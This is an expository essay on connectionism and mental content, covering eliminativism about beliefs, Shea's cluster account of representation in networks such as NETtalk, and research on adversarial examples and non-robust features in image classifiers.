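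The philosopher Andy Clark accepts the weak conclusion and rejects the strong one. In *Dealing in Futures*, he expects the contents inside the brain to be "frequently alien", and cites as partial evidence the strange, isolated deficits of people with brain damage, which suggest that everyday abilities such as recognising faces break up into parts nobody would have predicted. But he thinks that when we attribute beliefs to someone, we are describing the skills of the whole person. He imagines a machine that can talk about mines, avoid them and tell them from rocks, using many small networks that each handle some unintuitive part of the job. In his view, we could correctly say that the machine knows about mines, even if no single network inside it does.

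### Could the network have discrete beliefs after all?

Step 2's claim about the network may be wrong. A word processor can scatter a sentence's parts across a computer's memory. Someone inspecting the memory would have trouble finding the sentence, but a programmer who knew the system could erase it without changing any other sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that Network A might also have a hidden, discrete code, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They leave it to their critics to show that such a code is likely.

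Other critics looked for beliefs in the activation patterns of the hidden units. Each sentence produces its own pattern, which is a point in activation space. "Dogs have fur" produces (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, while a pattern disappears as soon as the network receives another input. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it. This is a good objection to identifying long-standing beliefs with patterns, but the patterns could still have content while they occur. Shea later based his reply to eliminativism on clusters of such patterns.

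Perhaps, then, a long-standing belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern, much as dry sugar is disposed to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last, but object that they are not discrete. Because the same weights give Network A all its dispositions, Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one disposition helped produce an answer while another did not.

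Egan replies that symbolic theories have a similar problem. Nobody has a stored sentence for everything they believe, such as that no elephant fits into a teapot. Defenders of these theories therefore treat most long-standing beliefs as dispositions too, and Egan says they have not explained how such a belief comes to affect someone's reasoning. She suggests that a network's weights and learning history might explain its long-standing beliefs, and the current pattern in its hidden units its active belief.

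This suggestion could help with Clouseau. Network A turns one input into one answer with no steps in between. A network that passed through a series of patterns might produce the pattern for "the train is out of service" just before reaching its conclusion, and never produce the pattern for "the hotel is closed". That would distinguish the belief Clouseau used from the one he didn't, even if the same weights stored both.

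### Discrete causes at a higher level

Egan mainly objects to inferring what a proposition's representation causes from how the network stores it. Even if a network has no separate part for a proposition, its representation of that proposition may still have effects. Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that representations spread over many units have no effects, and Egan says they don't attempt to.

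She also argues that a cause can be discrete in one science without being discrete in the science below it. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists single out as a cause even if biochemists describing the same molecules would not. The example is not ideal, since the mutation changes a single letter of DNA and so is discrete in biochemistry too. Temperature would be a better example. No part of a gas is its temperature, and the molecules that determine the temperature also determine the pressure, yet a thermometer responds to the temperature and a pressure gauge to the pressure.

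Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack the same assumption. They take Ramsey and colleagues to hold that if some units and connections are active, every representation they encode is active too. Their counterexample is, according to Egan, a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though the network stores it in a distributed way. If Egan is right, distributed storage does not always rule out discreteness. Larger networks trained on many facts at once may still store them in a way that nobody can separate.

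In Egan's view, a theory can also fail to support folk psychology without refuting it. Quantum theory has no term for tables, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables. A symbolic theory of the mind would vindicate folk psychology, because it posits a stored sentence for a belief. A connectionist theory may posit nothing that corresponds to a belief in this way, but it would contradict folk psychology only if ordinary people had views about how the brain stores beliefs. Egan argues that they don't. Children attribute beliefs and desires competently by six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about the inner structure of these states. She thinks that discovering our memories are distributed would not refute folk psychology, whereas discovering that Martians moved our bodies by remote control would, because our behaviour would then not come from our own beliefs.

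Another argument depends more directly on the coffee example. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Martin Davies considers someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer. Davies thinks that common sense attributes both inferences to a single inner state, the person's grasp of the concept "bachelor". Smolensky's network has no single pattern for coffee to use in every inference about it, so a mind built like that would not grasp the concept. This argument depends on how the network represents coffee as well as how it stores information. But the problem is that the patterns change with the context, and a network that built "coffee" from the same microfeatures every time would pass Davies's test. Egan again replies that saying someone has a concept does not commit us to any view about which inner states that person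 uses.

Clark tried to identify which beliefs cause an action without finding a separate state for each one. Stich reports in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that Clark's method is to ask what would have happened if the person had lacked the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would still have called if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not, however her brain stores them.

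Stich objects that the test fails when a person has another belief that would have led to the same conclusion. Suppose that Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. If he had lacked it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the belief about the train was not the cause, although it was. An obvious repair is to imagine the belief about the hotel switched off, and then ask what would have happened without the belief about the train. But Ramsey and colleagues deny that one belief in their network can be switched off without disturbing the other. Clark's test therefore separates the relevant beliefs from the irrelevant ones, but it can't always identify which of several relevant beliefs caused the conclusion.

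Clark's *Beyond Eliminativism* has a better answer to the claim that networks storing the same information have nothing in common. It argues that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that are physically quite different. Networks A and B have in common that they both accept "Dogs have fur", even though you couldn't see this from a list of their weights.

Clark later gave up more of folk psychology. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, quotes him as rejecting the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent". Clark now took a believer to be, roughly, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. To exclude robots that merely behave like believers, he added that a believer must be conscious and able to notice its own past mistakes in applying a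 concept. Stich replied that his cat probably could not notice such mistakes, but that several members of his family would protest at the idea that it had no beliefs.

### Stich's later doubts

By 1991, Stich himself no longer trusted the inference from "folk psychology is false" to "beliefs do not exist." He argued that even if folk psychology is badly wrong, showing that the word "belief" refers to nothing requires a theory of reference. On a simple version of one such theory, the terms of any theory refer only to things that theory describes almost entirely correctly. That makes eliminativism trivial, because every theory probably contains some errors, and if small errors were enough to prevent its terms from referring, nothing we now believe in would exist.

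Lycan preferred the opposite view. He thought that "belief" refers imperfectly to some real kind of inner state, which a mature psychology will describe, and that people may be wrong about most of its properties. Ramsey and colleagues had replied that by this standard phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things released, would exist too, because it would be oxygen, about which those chemists had made many mistakes. They concluded that the right theory of reference must lie between the two extremes.

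Stich came to think that this reply was a mistake and that there is no right theory for such cases. He suggests imagining that scientists replace the claims of a theory one believes, one after another, and asking at each stage whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people who try this lose any clear intuition once the theory has become seriously wrong. He concedes that he lacks the data to prove this. But if he is right, the worse folk psychology turns out to be, the less sense it makes to ask whether beliefs exist. The strong form of eliminativism would then be neither true nor false.

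He also doubted that philosophers could determine what folk psychology includes by reflection alone. They had disagreed for years about whether ordinary people think of beliefs as discrete inner causes, and in 1994 Stich counted himself among those who had made claims about this without evidence. He wrote that if the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think a belief is, somebody will have to do empirical work to find out what they think.

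## NETtalk: Shea's case against reading content from single units

The hidden units of connectionist networks often respond to odd mixtures of things, which seems to support weak eliminativism. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, attributed this apparent support to the habit of interpreting networks one unit at a time. One of his main examples was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Its makers had studied both its individual units and the activity of its whole hidden layer.

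### A network that reads aloud

English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". Commercial speech programs of the 1980s combined pronunciation rules with a large table of exceptions. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network on examples instead.

NETtalk receives seven letters at a time and produces the phoneme, or basic speech sound, for the middle one. The text then moves along by one letter. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units.

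Most of the output units stand for ways of producing a sound. For the "b" in "bet", the units for "voiced", "labial" and "stop" should be on, because the vocal cords vibrate while the lips block the air. The "p" in "pet" has the same code, except that "voiced" is off. Five other units represent stress and syllable boundaries. A program compares the network's output with the code for every phoneme and picks the closest.

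After training on the 1,000 most common English words, a version of NETtalk with 120 hidden units got 98 per cent of the phonemes right. Without further training, it got 77 per cent right on the whole dictionary of 20,012 words. It had not simply memorised its training words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights of the 80-unit network could hold about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took up nearly two million. Any explanation of NETtalk therefore has to account for its success on new words.

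### Single units and the whole layer

A typical input strongly activated about a fifth of the 80 hidden units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could describe a few of the units simply, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. So they also analyzed the layer as a whole. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they calculated each hidden unit's average activation. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional activation space. They joined the closest points into groups, then the closest groups into larger groups, until they had a single tree.

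The main division in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowels were then grouped by letter, so the different pronunciations of "a" were near each other. The consonants were grouped more by sound. The researchers repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and nobody could match a unit in one network to a unit with the same function in another. But the three trees had the same structure apart from some details.

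Because the researchers averaged over each pairing first, this analysis could not have revealed a group that cut across the pairings, such as letters near the end of a word. The method also produces a tree from any set of points, even evenly scattered ones, so a tree does not prove that there are separate clusters. The clean split between vowels and consonants is still good evidence that the layer as a whole distinguished them.

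The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as two characteristic patterns across all the hidden units, rather than one unit for vowels and another for consonants. Yet one unit responded only to vowels, so either that unit or the vowel pattern could carry the content "vowel." Testing which one does would require altering one while leaving the other unchanged. The closest test in the NETtalk paper was random damage to the weights. Performance declined only gradually, and the researchers concluded that no single unit was essential.

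### Four complaints about the microfeatural assumption

Researchers who make the microfeatural assumption infer each unit's content from what the inputs that activate it have in common. They then take a pattern across the layer to represent a combination of these contents, weighted by how active each unit is.

Suppose a small network has two hidden units and sorts speech sounds. Plosives are sounds like "p" and "t", which block the air completely. Fricatives are sounds like "f" and "s", which force it through a narrow gap. The sounds of each kind produce activations near these values:

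| Sounds | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Plosives | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Fricatives | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Read on its own, unit 1 means "vowel or fricative" and unit 2 means "vowel or plosive". But if we plot the two units' activations against each other, the patterns form three clusters, whose obvious contents are "vowel", "plosive" and "fricative".

Shea's main worry is that reading units one by one yields complex contents, often disjunctive (joined by "or"), that look nothing like those of folk psychology. This makes critics suspect that connectionism entails eliminativism, and some connectionists have welcomed that conclusion. Shea instead takes the strangeness of these contents as a reason to reject the microfeatural assumption. This reason would be weak by itself, since a network might really have strange contents, but he has three further objections.

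First, the contents are holistic. Suppose we add a third unit to the small network that responds to plosives and fricatives. Every pattern now includes that unit, so the content of every pattern changes, even though the three clusters remain.

Reading content from single units also implies that different networks rarely share contents. Suppose a second network has three hidden units, with activations near (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) for vowels, (0.8, 0.2, 0.8) for plosives and (0.1, 0.8, 0.8) for fricatives. Its first unit means "plosive", its second means "fricative" and its third is on for everything. None of these contents occurs in the first network, although both networks separate the same three kinds of sound.

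Finally, Shea finds it unclear how microfeatures could explain a network's success on new samples. This seems overstated. The first network will treat a new vowel that activates both its units much like the old vowels, and we can explain this in terms of the units.

The example also shows that units with odd contents can form patterns with plain contents. A sound that is both "vowel or fricative" and "vowel or plosive" is a vowel. Linguists also have a single word for "vowel or fricative" sounds, which a speaker can hold for as long as a breath lasts, as in "aah" and "sss". They call them continuants. Whether a content sounds disjunctive therefore depends partly on the describer's vocabulary. If a later unit took input only from unit 1, "continuant" would be a good description of what it used.

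### Units that carry information without representing anything

Shea also points out that the microfeatural method assigns contents even to a network with random weights. Before training, each unit already responds more to some inputs than to others, so a researcher could write a disjunction for every unit. He thinks this refutes the method, since nobody has reason to think that an untrained network represents anything.

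In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea develops this point in reply to Fodor. Connectionists say that representations are distributed, and Fodor asked what they are distributed over. If the answer is neurons, connectionism is only a claim about the brain's hardware. If the answer is other representations, it is the old idea of building complex concepts out of simple ones. Shea thinks representations can instead be distributed over units that carry information but represent nothing. A unit carries information about vowels if its activity makes a vowel more or less likely, but that is not enough for it to represent vowels.

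His clearest example is a network that classifies colours. One version received the brightness of a colour sample at 12 wavelengths, with each reading written as an eight-digit binary number, one digit per input unit. A reading of 211 is 11010011 and a reading of 212 is 11010100. One could say that the unit for the first digit represents "at least 128". But the unit for the last digit shows only whether the reading is odd, which has nothing to do with colour, so it makes sense only together with the other seven units.

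Shea (2007) used this approach in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* to argue that connectionist systems do have representations. He later summarised the article as describing networks in which patterns across hidden units represent something, although the individual units do not.

### Clusters as vehicles

Shea asks what vehicles would have to be like for their contents to explain how a network works. He sets four requirements for a description of them:

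1. It should abstract away from particular activation patterns and weights.
2. It should capture a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it does its task.
3. It should apply to other networks trained on the same problem.
4. It should help to explain why the network succeeds on samples outside its training set.

A complete list of weights can be used to predict everything a network will do, but it fails the first and third requirements because two networks that do the same job usually have different weights. Shea proposes clusters in activation space instead. To find them, a researcher presents the training samples again after training, keeps those the network classifies correctly, and plots the pattern each one produces in the hidden layer. Points that lie close together, compared with the spread of the whole set, form a cluster.

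Closeness matters because the next layer applies the same weights to every pattern, so similar patterns have similar effects. In the two-unit network, suppose a later unit has weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1.3 and a ReLU. Vowels give it 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.3 = 0.4, plosives −0.4 and fricatives −0.3, so only vowels activate it. A new vowel at (0.8, 0.9) also gives 0.4. The network has never produced this exact pattern before, but it falls in the vowel cluster and has the same effect as the old ones. Clusters are meant to explain success on new samples in this way.

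Distance is only a rough guide to these effects, however. If the next layer ignored unit 2, it would treat vowels and fricatives alike, even though they are 0.7 apart. Shea therefore suggests measuring distances by the difference they make to the next layer. But he adds that researchers who do this should also consider the resulting contents, and draw the clusters so that the contents are relatively simple and non-disjunctive. Anyone who followed this advice could not then cite the simple contents as a discovery about the network.

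In the stronger version of the proposal, the exact position of a pattern within its cluster doesn't matter, just as an engineer ignores the exact voltage in a computer's wire and treats anything below about 1.4 volts as a 0 and anything above as a 1. This would lose too much for NETtalk, because all the vowels are on one side of the tree but the network has to pronounce them differently, so their positions within the group matter. Shea allows for this with several levels of description, in which large clusters contain smaller ones. In a more modest version, the centres of the clusters are the basic vehicles and every other pattern is a mixture of them.

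### How a cluster gets its content, and how it can be wrong

Shea assigns content to a cluster by looking at all the samples that fall in it. The cluster represents the property that these samples share and that distinguishes them from samples in the layer's other clusters. The property must also be causally or constitutively relevant to whether a sample has the properties that the outputs represent. When a new sample activates the cluster, the network represents that sample as having the property.

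In the small network, the samples near (0.9, 0.8) are all vowels and those in the other clusters are not. Being a vowel is part of being the sound "ee", so it is constitutively relevant to an output that represents "ee". The cluster therefore means "vowel".

The rule applies only if the network succeeds on new samples because they share a task-relevant property with old samples in the same clusters. If a network merely fits its training data, its clusters have no content.

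A cluster can also misrepresent. Suppose a new fricative lands at (0.8, 0.7), among the vowels. The later unit receives 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.3 = 0.2 and becomes active, so the network has represented a fricative as a vowel. This mistake usually leads to a wrong output, though a second mistake may happen to correct it. The possibility of error is important because a state that merely carries information can't be wrong.

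The rule has trouble with networks that rely on a misleading clue. Shea retells a story, which the researchers involved never published, about a network trained to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on the original photographs and failed badly on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to tell them apart by the light. Shea says the network had become sensitive to the wrong property. But the light has no causal bearing on whether a tank is there, so under his rule no cluster could represent it. On the permissive definition, the light would be one of this network's features, and anyone planning to use the network would want to know about it.

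### Why Shea expects familiar contents

People train networks to recognise things they already have words for, such as colours, speech sounds, or the difference between mines and rocks in sonar recordings. The outputs represent these things, and the contents of the clusters have to be relevant to the outputs, so Shea expects those contents to be fairly familiar too.

Shea supports this with several networks besides NETtalk. Hinton trained one to answer questions about family relationships, and its hidden layer became sensitive to people's age and nationality. Jeffrey Elman trained another to predict the next word in a text. Its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs, then living things from non-living things, then humans from animals.

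Shea cautions that "this is an empirical matter" and that researchers would have to apply his rule to many more networks. He also mentions a possible objection, that cluster analysis has found familiar properties because those are the ones researchers looked for. This is a serious possibility for NETtalk, because researchers grouped the data by letter and sound and averaged it before clustering.

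NETtalk is also weaker evidence than Shea suggests for another reason. He says that each output unit stands for one phoneme and that the outputs do not mark the difference between vowels and consonants. According to Sejnowski and Rosenberg, the output units stand for properties such as "voiced", and each phoneme is a combination of them. Three of these units record the height of a vowel. The stress units also receive one kind of code for vowels and another for all other letters. The correct answers used in training therefore showed whether each letter was a vowel, so the experimenters had already put the hidden layer's main division into those answers. Hinton's and Elman's networks are better evidence, because nobody had labelled people by nationality or words as nouns.

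The output layer of NETtalk is a good example of the microfeatural assumption. Each unit has its own content, and a pattern's content combines the contents of its units, because the experimenters assigned those meanings. They assigned no meanings to the hidden units, so reading those units the same way needs independent support.

### What the argument takes for granted

Shea assumes that some properties are natural and others are not. If all the samples in one cluster are red, they are also all "red or blue or green or yellow", so he has to explain why the cluster represents red instead. He answers that being "red or blue or green or yellow" plays no part in any causal law. Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far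 has been both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds examined after that date to be blue. Most theories of content and of scientific explanation need some way to exclude such properties, so Shea is entitled to assume that one exists.

But this means his rule excludes most disjunctive contents before anyone has looked at a network. If a cluster contained only cats and cars, the rule could not assign it the content "cat or car". So the rule is part of the reason that clusters don't have disjunctive contents. Excluding disjunctions does not exclude unfamiliar contents, because a property can figure in the laws of chemistry even if no chemist has heard of it.

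The argument also relies on people having given the outputs their contents. The clusters get their contents from the outputs, which represent what the experimenter trained them to represent. Without an agreed interpretation of the outputs, nobody could pick out the correctly classified samples that define the clusters. Shea suggests that evolution might play the experimenter's role for animals. Certain cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving objects and trigger a snap of the tongue, and both facts helped researchers conclude that the cells are for catching flies. An artificial network that learns without being given correct answers would need some other source of content for its outputs.

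Finally, Shea restricts his prediction to networks trained on tasks that people also perform. If a network predicts something that no person can, the properties it relies on may be unknown even if its outputs are easy to describe. Even on an everyday task, a network can rely on properties that people don't notice, as some image classifiers do.

If the prediction is right, it answers weak eliminativism, at least for networks of this kind. It doesn't answer Ramsey and colleagues' argument, which depends on how a network stores propositions, not on whether its contents are familiar.

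### Comparing networks of different sizes

The philosopher Paul Churchland had already proposed, in his "state-space semantics", that the content of a pattern depends on its position in activation space. At first he explained position in terms of the axes, and so in terms of what single units represent.

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of hidden units could then never share a content, because each unit would add a dimension of meaning. For example, "wet and drinkable" is a different content from "wet, drinkable and H₂O". They also argued that two states can't have similar contents unless it makes sense for them to have the same content.

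According to Shea, Churchland changed his view in 1998 because of an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. He came to hold that a point's content depends on its position relative to other points that have content, and on its causal relations to things in the world.

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the samples in four ways, using between 1 and 96 input units, and gave the networks between 1 and 10 hidden units. After training, they measured the distance between the hidden-layer activations for each pair of samples and ranked the pairs from closest to farthest. They then compared the rankings of different networks, scoring each comparison from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

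The method can compare networks with different numbers of units. In the two-unit speech network, the distance from vowels to fricatives is 0.7, from vowels to plosives 0.8, and from plosives to fricatives about 1.06. In the three-unit network, the same distances are 0.6, 0.7 and about 0.92. If we treat each cluster as a single sample, the distances are in the same order in both networks and the score is 1, although the two networks' units respond to quite different things.

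Laakso and Cottrell found high scores between all their networks except those with only one or two hidden units. When they compared the input layers instead, the scores were not high, so the shared arrangement came from training.

Shea uses this to answer Fodor and Lepore. If clusters are the vehicles of content, an extra hidden unit need not add a dimension of meaning, and networks of different sizes can have clusters with the same contents. He agrees that contents can be similar only if they could also be identical, and he counts two clusters as having the same content if his rule assigns them the same property.

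But he doesn't accept the score itself as a measure of content. Suppose a third speech network put plosives closest to fricatives and vowels farthest from fricatives. Its order would be the reverse of the order in the other two networks and its score would be −1, but it would still have clusters for vowels, plosives and fricatives. Two networks can also have a high score when their points don't form clusters.

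The colour networks were also an easy case. They all learned to give the same five answers to the same samples, and Shea thinks their hidden clusters were probably rough versions of those answers. So the experiment shows that networks of different sizes can arrange samples in the same way, but not that they share contents beyond the answers they were trained to give, as Hinton's and Elman's networks might.

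### Activity that has no separate parts

Some neuroscientists study the activity of a whole population of cells because they can't divide the cells by what they respond to. Burnston argues in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* that this is a problem for a theory Shea published in 2018. As Burnston reads it, the theory requires different contents to have different physical parts of the brain as their vehicles. The causal interactions between these parts would then carry out the steps of an algorithm.

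Cells in the prefrontal cortex do not fit this picture, because a single cell often responds to several aspects of a task at once. Researchers therefore treat the activity of the whole population as a point moving through a space with one dimension per cell, and study how each aspect of the task affects the point's path. Burnston concludes that no separate part of the population carries its own content.

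This objection doesn't refute the earlier cluster proposal, because clusters are separate regions of activation space, not separate parts of a network. Every cluster involves all the units in a layer, and the layer's activation pattern falls in different regions at different times.

But a layer that represents several things at once is a problem for clusters too. If a speech network represents stress as well as sound, it needs one cluster for stressed vowels and another for unstressed vowels. Ten independent yes-or-no properties, including stress, give 1,024 possible combinations. A later unit that depends only on stress responds to what 512 of these have in common. This is a feature on the permissive definition, but it does not correspond to any one compact cluster.

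Burnston still thinks that representations have real vehicles. He would identify them by the distinguishable effect each aspect of the task has on the activity of the whole population of units. In NETtalk, the vehicle for stress would be the difference stress makes to the pattern of activity, whatever the sound.

### Directions instead of clusters

If stress always changes the pattern in the same way, that change is a direction in activation space. The network can then represent ten independent properties with ten directions instead of 1,024 clusters.

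Shea partly anticipated this. He noted that some clusters may be sums of others, and proposed counting only the basic ones as vehicles. If pictures of dogs produce (1, 0) and pictures of cats produce (0, 1), a cluster at (1, 1) for pictures of both needs no separate explanation. He suggested finding the basic vehicles with principal components analysis, which looks for the perpendicular directions along which the patterns vary most. But he warned that many sets of directions can describe the same points equally well, so he wanted most of the chosen directions to correspond to clusters that occur.

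This works for a small network in which each property sometimes appears alone. It is less useful when many features are active at once, because a feature may then never appear alone. Principal components analysis also can't find more directions than a layer has units, and in superposition there are more features than units. For such layers researchers need a different method, like a sparse autoencoder, and some other safeguard against choosing directions just because they look familiar.

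Directions can meet Shea's four requirements as well as clusters do. A direction is not tied to any single pattern, and the next layer can use it in one step. Two networks can represent the same property along different directions. A new sample can produce a pattern that extends along an existing direction, which would help explain why the network treats the sample correctly.

Clusters describe some arrangements better than single directions do. Suppose one cluster lies at (0.5, 0.5) and four others lie at (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). No single direction separates the middle cluster from the rest, because along any direction it lies at the average of the other four. Several later units together could still pick it out.

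Shea's reason for expecting familiar contents doesn't depend on this choice, because it comes from the human meaning of the outputs and the rule that contents must be relevant to them. Applying the same rule to directions would give the same reason to expect familiar contents, and would require the same assumptions about natural properties and human tasks.

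## Image classifiers that use patterns people do not notice

Shea expected familiar contents in networks trained on tasks that people also perform. Sorting photographs of dogs, frogs and trucks is such a task, but some evidence from image classifiers goes against this expectation. It comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In the best-known case, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so little that people see no difference, and a classifier that had recognised the panda then labelled it a gibbon. To find such a change, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's score for the wrong label, changes every pixel slightly to raise that score, and repeats.

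Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers fooled by adversarial examples are often responding to real patterns, which people cannot see but which help the classifiers label ordinary photographs correctly. Many researchers had taken adversarial examples to be faults in the classifier, due for instance to quirks of its training data.

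### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to each input, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. This is the broadest of the definitions that Elhage and colleagues later considered and rejected. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and with E for the average over all inputs, they distinguish:

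- **Useful features:** E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so the feature correlates with the correct label.
- **Robustly useful features:** E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where "inf" picks the most damaging change δ that the attacker is allowed to make. The feature still correlates with the label under attack.
- **Useful, non-robust features:** the first condition holds for some ρ clearly above zero, but the second fails for every γ ≥ 0.

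Suppose dogs are labelled 1 and cats −1, and both are equally common. One feature measures ear shape and is 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. Another measures a faint checkerboard. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every other pixel is 0.01 brighter than its neighbours in photographs of dogs and 0.01 darker in those of cats. If we scale this feature to 1 and −1 as well, both features have a usefulness of 1.

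Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.015. This barely affects the ears, and their feature might drop from 1 to 0.9. But the attacker can darken every other pixel and brighten the rest, which turns the difference of 0.01 into −0.02 and takes the checkerboard feature from 1 to −2. A classifier that adds the two features gives an ordinary dog a score of 1 + 1 = 2. It gives the altered dog 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and labels it "cat". Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both features, because both predict the label.

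### Training on photographs with the wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain patterns that people do not notice, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a classifier in the usual way, then altered each training photograph until the classifier gave it a different label. They kept the changes very small. The largest change they allowed, if spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers that make up a photograph, would shift each number by about two of its 255 steps of brightness.

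They then replaced each correct label with the one the classifier now gave, so to a person the training set looked entirely mislabelled. In one version they picked the new label at random. In the other they used the next class on the list, so every deer became a "dog" and every dog became a "frog". They trained a new classifier on the altered, relabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did the same with nine groups of animals from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

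| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a classifier that had learned what the animals in its training set visibly looked like would call an ordinary dog a "frog" and get nearly everything wrong. The new classifier could be right about dogs only by using patterns that the small changes had added to the photographs of deer, so those patterns must also be present in ordinary photographs of dogs.

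The result could also explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabelled set made with one of them, ResNet-50. The better a design learned from this set, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled ordinary classifiers of that design. Separately trained networks seem to pick up similar faint patterns.

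### A problem for the human-concept definition and for Shea

If no person can understand the faint patterns, the human-concept definition doesn't count them as features, though the permissive definition does. A complete list of a classifier's features under the human-concept definition would then leave out part of what determines its answers. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a classifier can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier.

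This case is a problem for Shea because the conditions for his prediction seem to hold. People perform the task, they gave the outputs their meaning, and the classifier succeeds on new samples. His rule lets him exclude a pattern that has no causal bearing on whether the photograph shows a dog, as it excluded the morning light in the story about the tanks. But he wanted contents to explain success on new samples, and here an excluded pattern would be part of the explanation.

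Shea has a better reply, which is that the experiment altered inputs and recorded outputs but did not examine hidden layers. When the network labels an altered dog "frog", its activation pattern may have landed in a cluster that represents frogs. The mistake would then have a familiar content, even if its cause was unfamiliar. Shea's prediction may therefore hold for layers close to the output. Earlier layers must still detect the faint pattern, however, and this experiment cannot show whether they have a vehicle for it.

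### Leaks, bugs and borrowed labels

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. One concern was that the small changes might include faint traces of things people can see. An attack that pushes a photograph towards "frog" could make it very slightly greener, and over thousands of photographs a classifier might learn that frogs are green. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten features that provably withstand small changes. A linear classifier using only these features, trained on the randomly relabelled set, reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs. Visible features therefore explain some of the 63.3 per cent, possibly much more than Goh found, since he used only a linear classifier. On the set with shifted labels, the same test gave 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that the paper's result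 for that set was better supported.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. He looked for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled their target 99.3 per cent of the time but carried over to a newly trained classifier only 1.7 per cent of the time, against 82.5 per cent for the standard attack. When he repeated the experiment with shifted labels using his own attack, the new classifier got 2.8 per cent of ordinary photographs right, compared with 33.2 per cent for the standard attack. (He allowed larger changes than Ilyas and colleagues, so his figures are not comparable with theirs.)

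Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint pattern. He generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, added a little noise to the pixels, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple rule can tell black from white even if every pixel changes by 0.9. But when he trained a network until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, it classified almost every test image differently after a change of only 0.01. These tiny changes did not correspond to any property that distinguished the two classes.

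In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. The reply is fair, but it means that a network's sensitivity to a strange pattern is not enough to show that the pattern is one of its features. Anyone interpreting the network also has to show that the pattern helps it with ordinary inputs.

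Wallace (2019) objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the result is a special case of a more general effect. He trained a classifier on unaltered photographs whose labels were all wrong, and it still did well on the original test set. The wrong labels came from another classifier, and its mistakes passed on some of what it had learned. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It labels a horse in a green field "frog", and a network trained on that mistake also learns to associate green with frogs.

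They regard this as the same process as in their own experiment, and they seem to be right. A network can learn from another network's mistakes only if something in the photographs both explains the mistakes and predicts the correct label. That could be something people easily see, such as a green background, so successful training on wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the pattern is strange. The evidence that it is strange is the small size of the changes.

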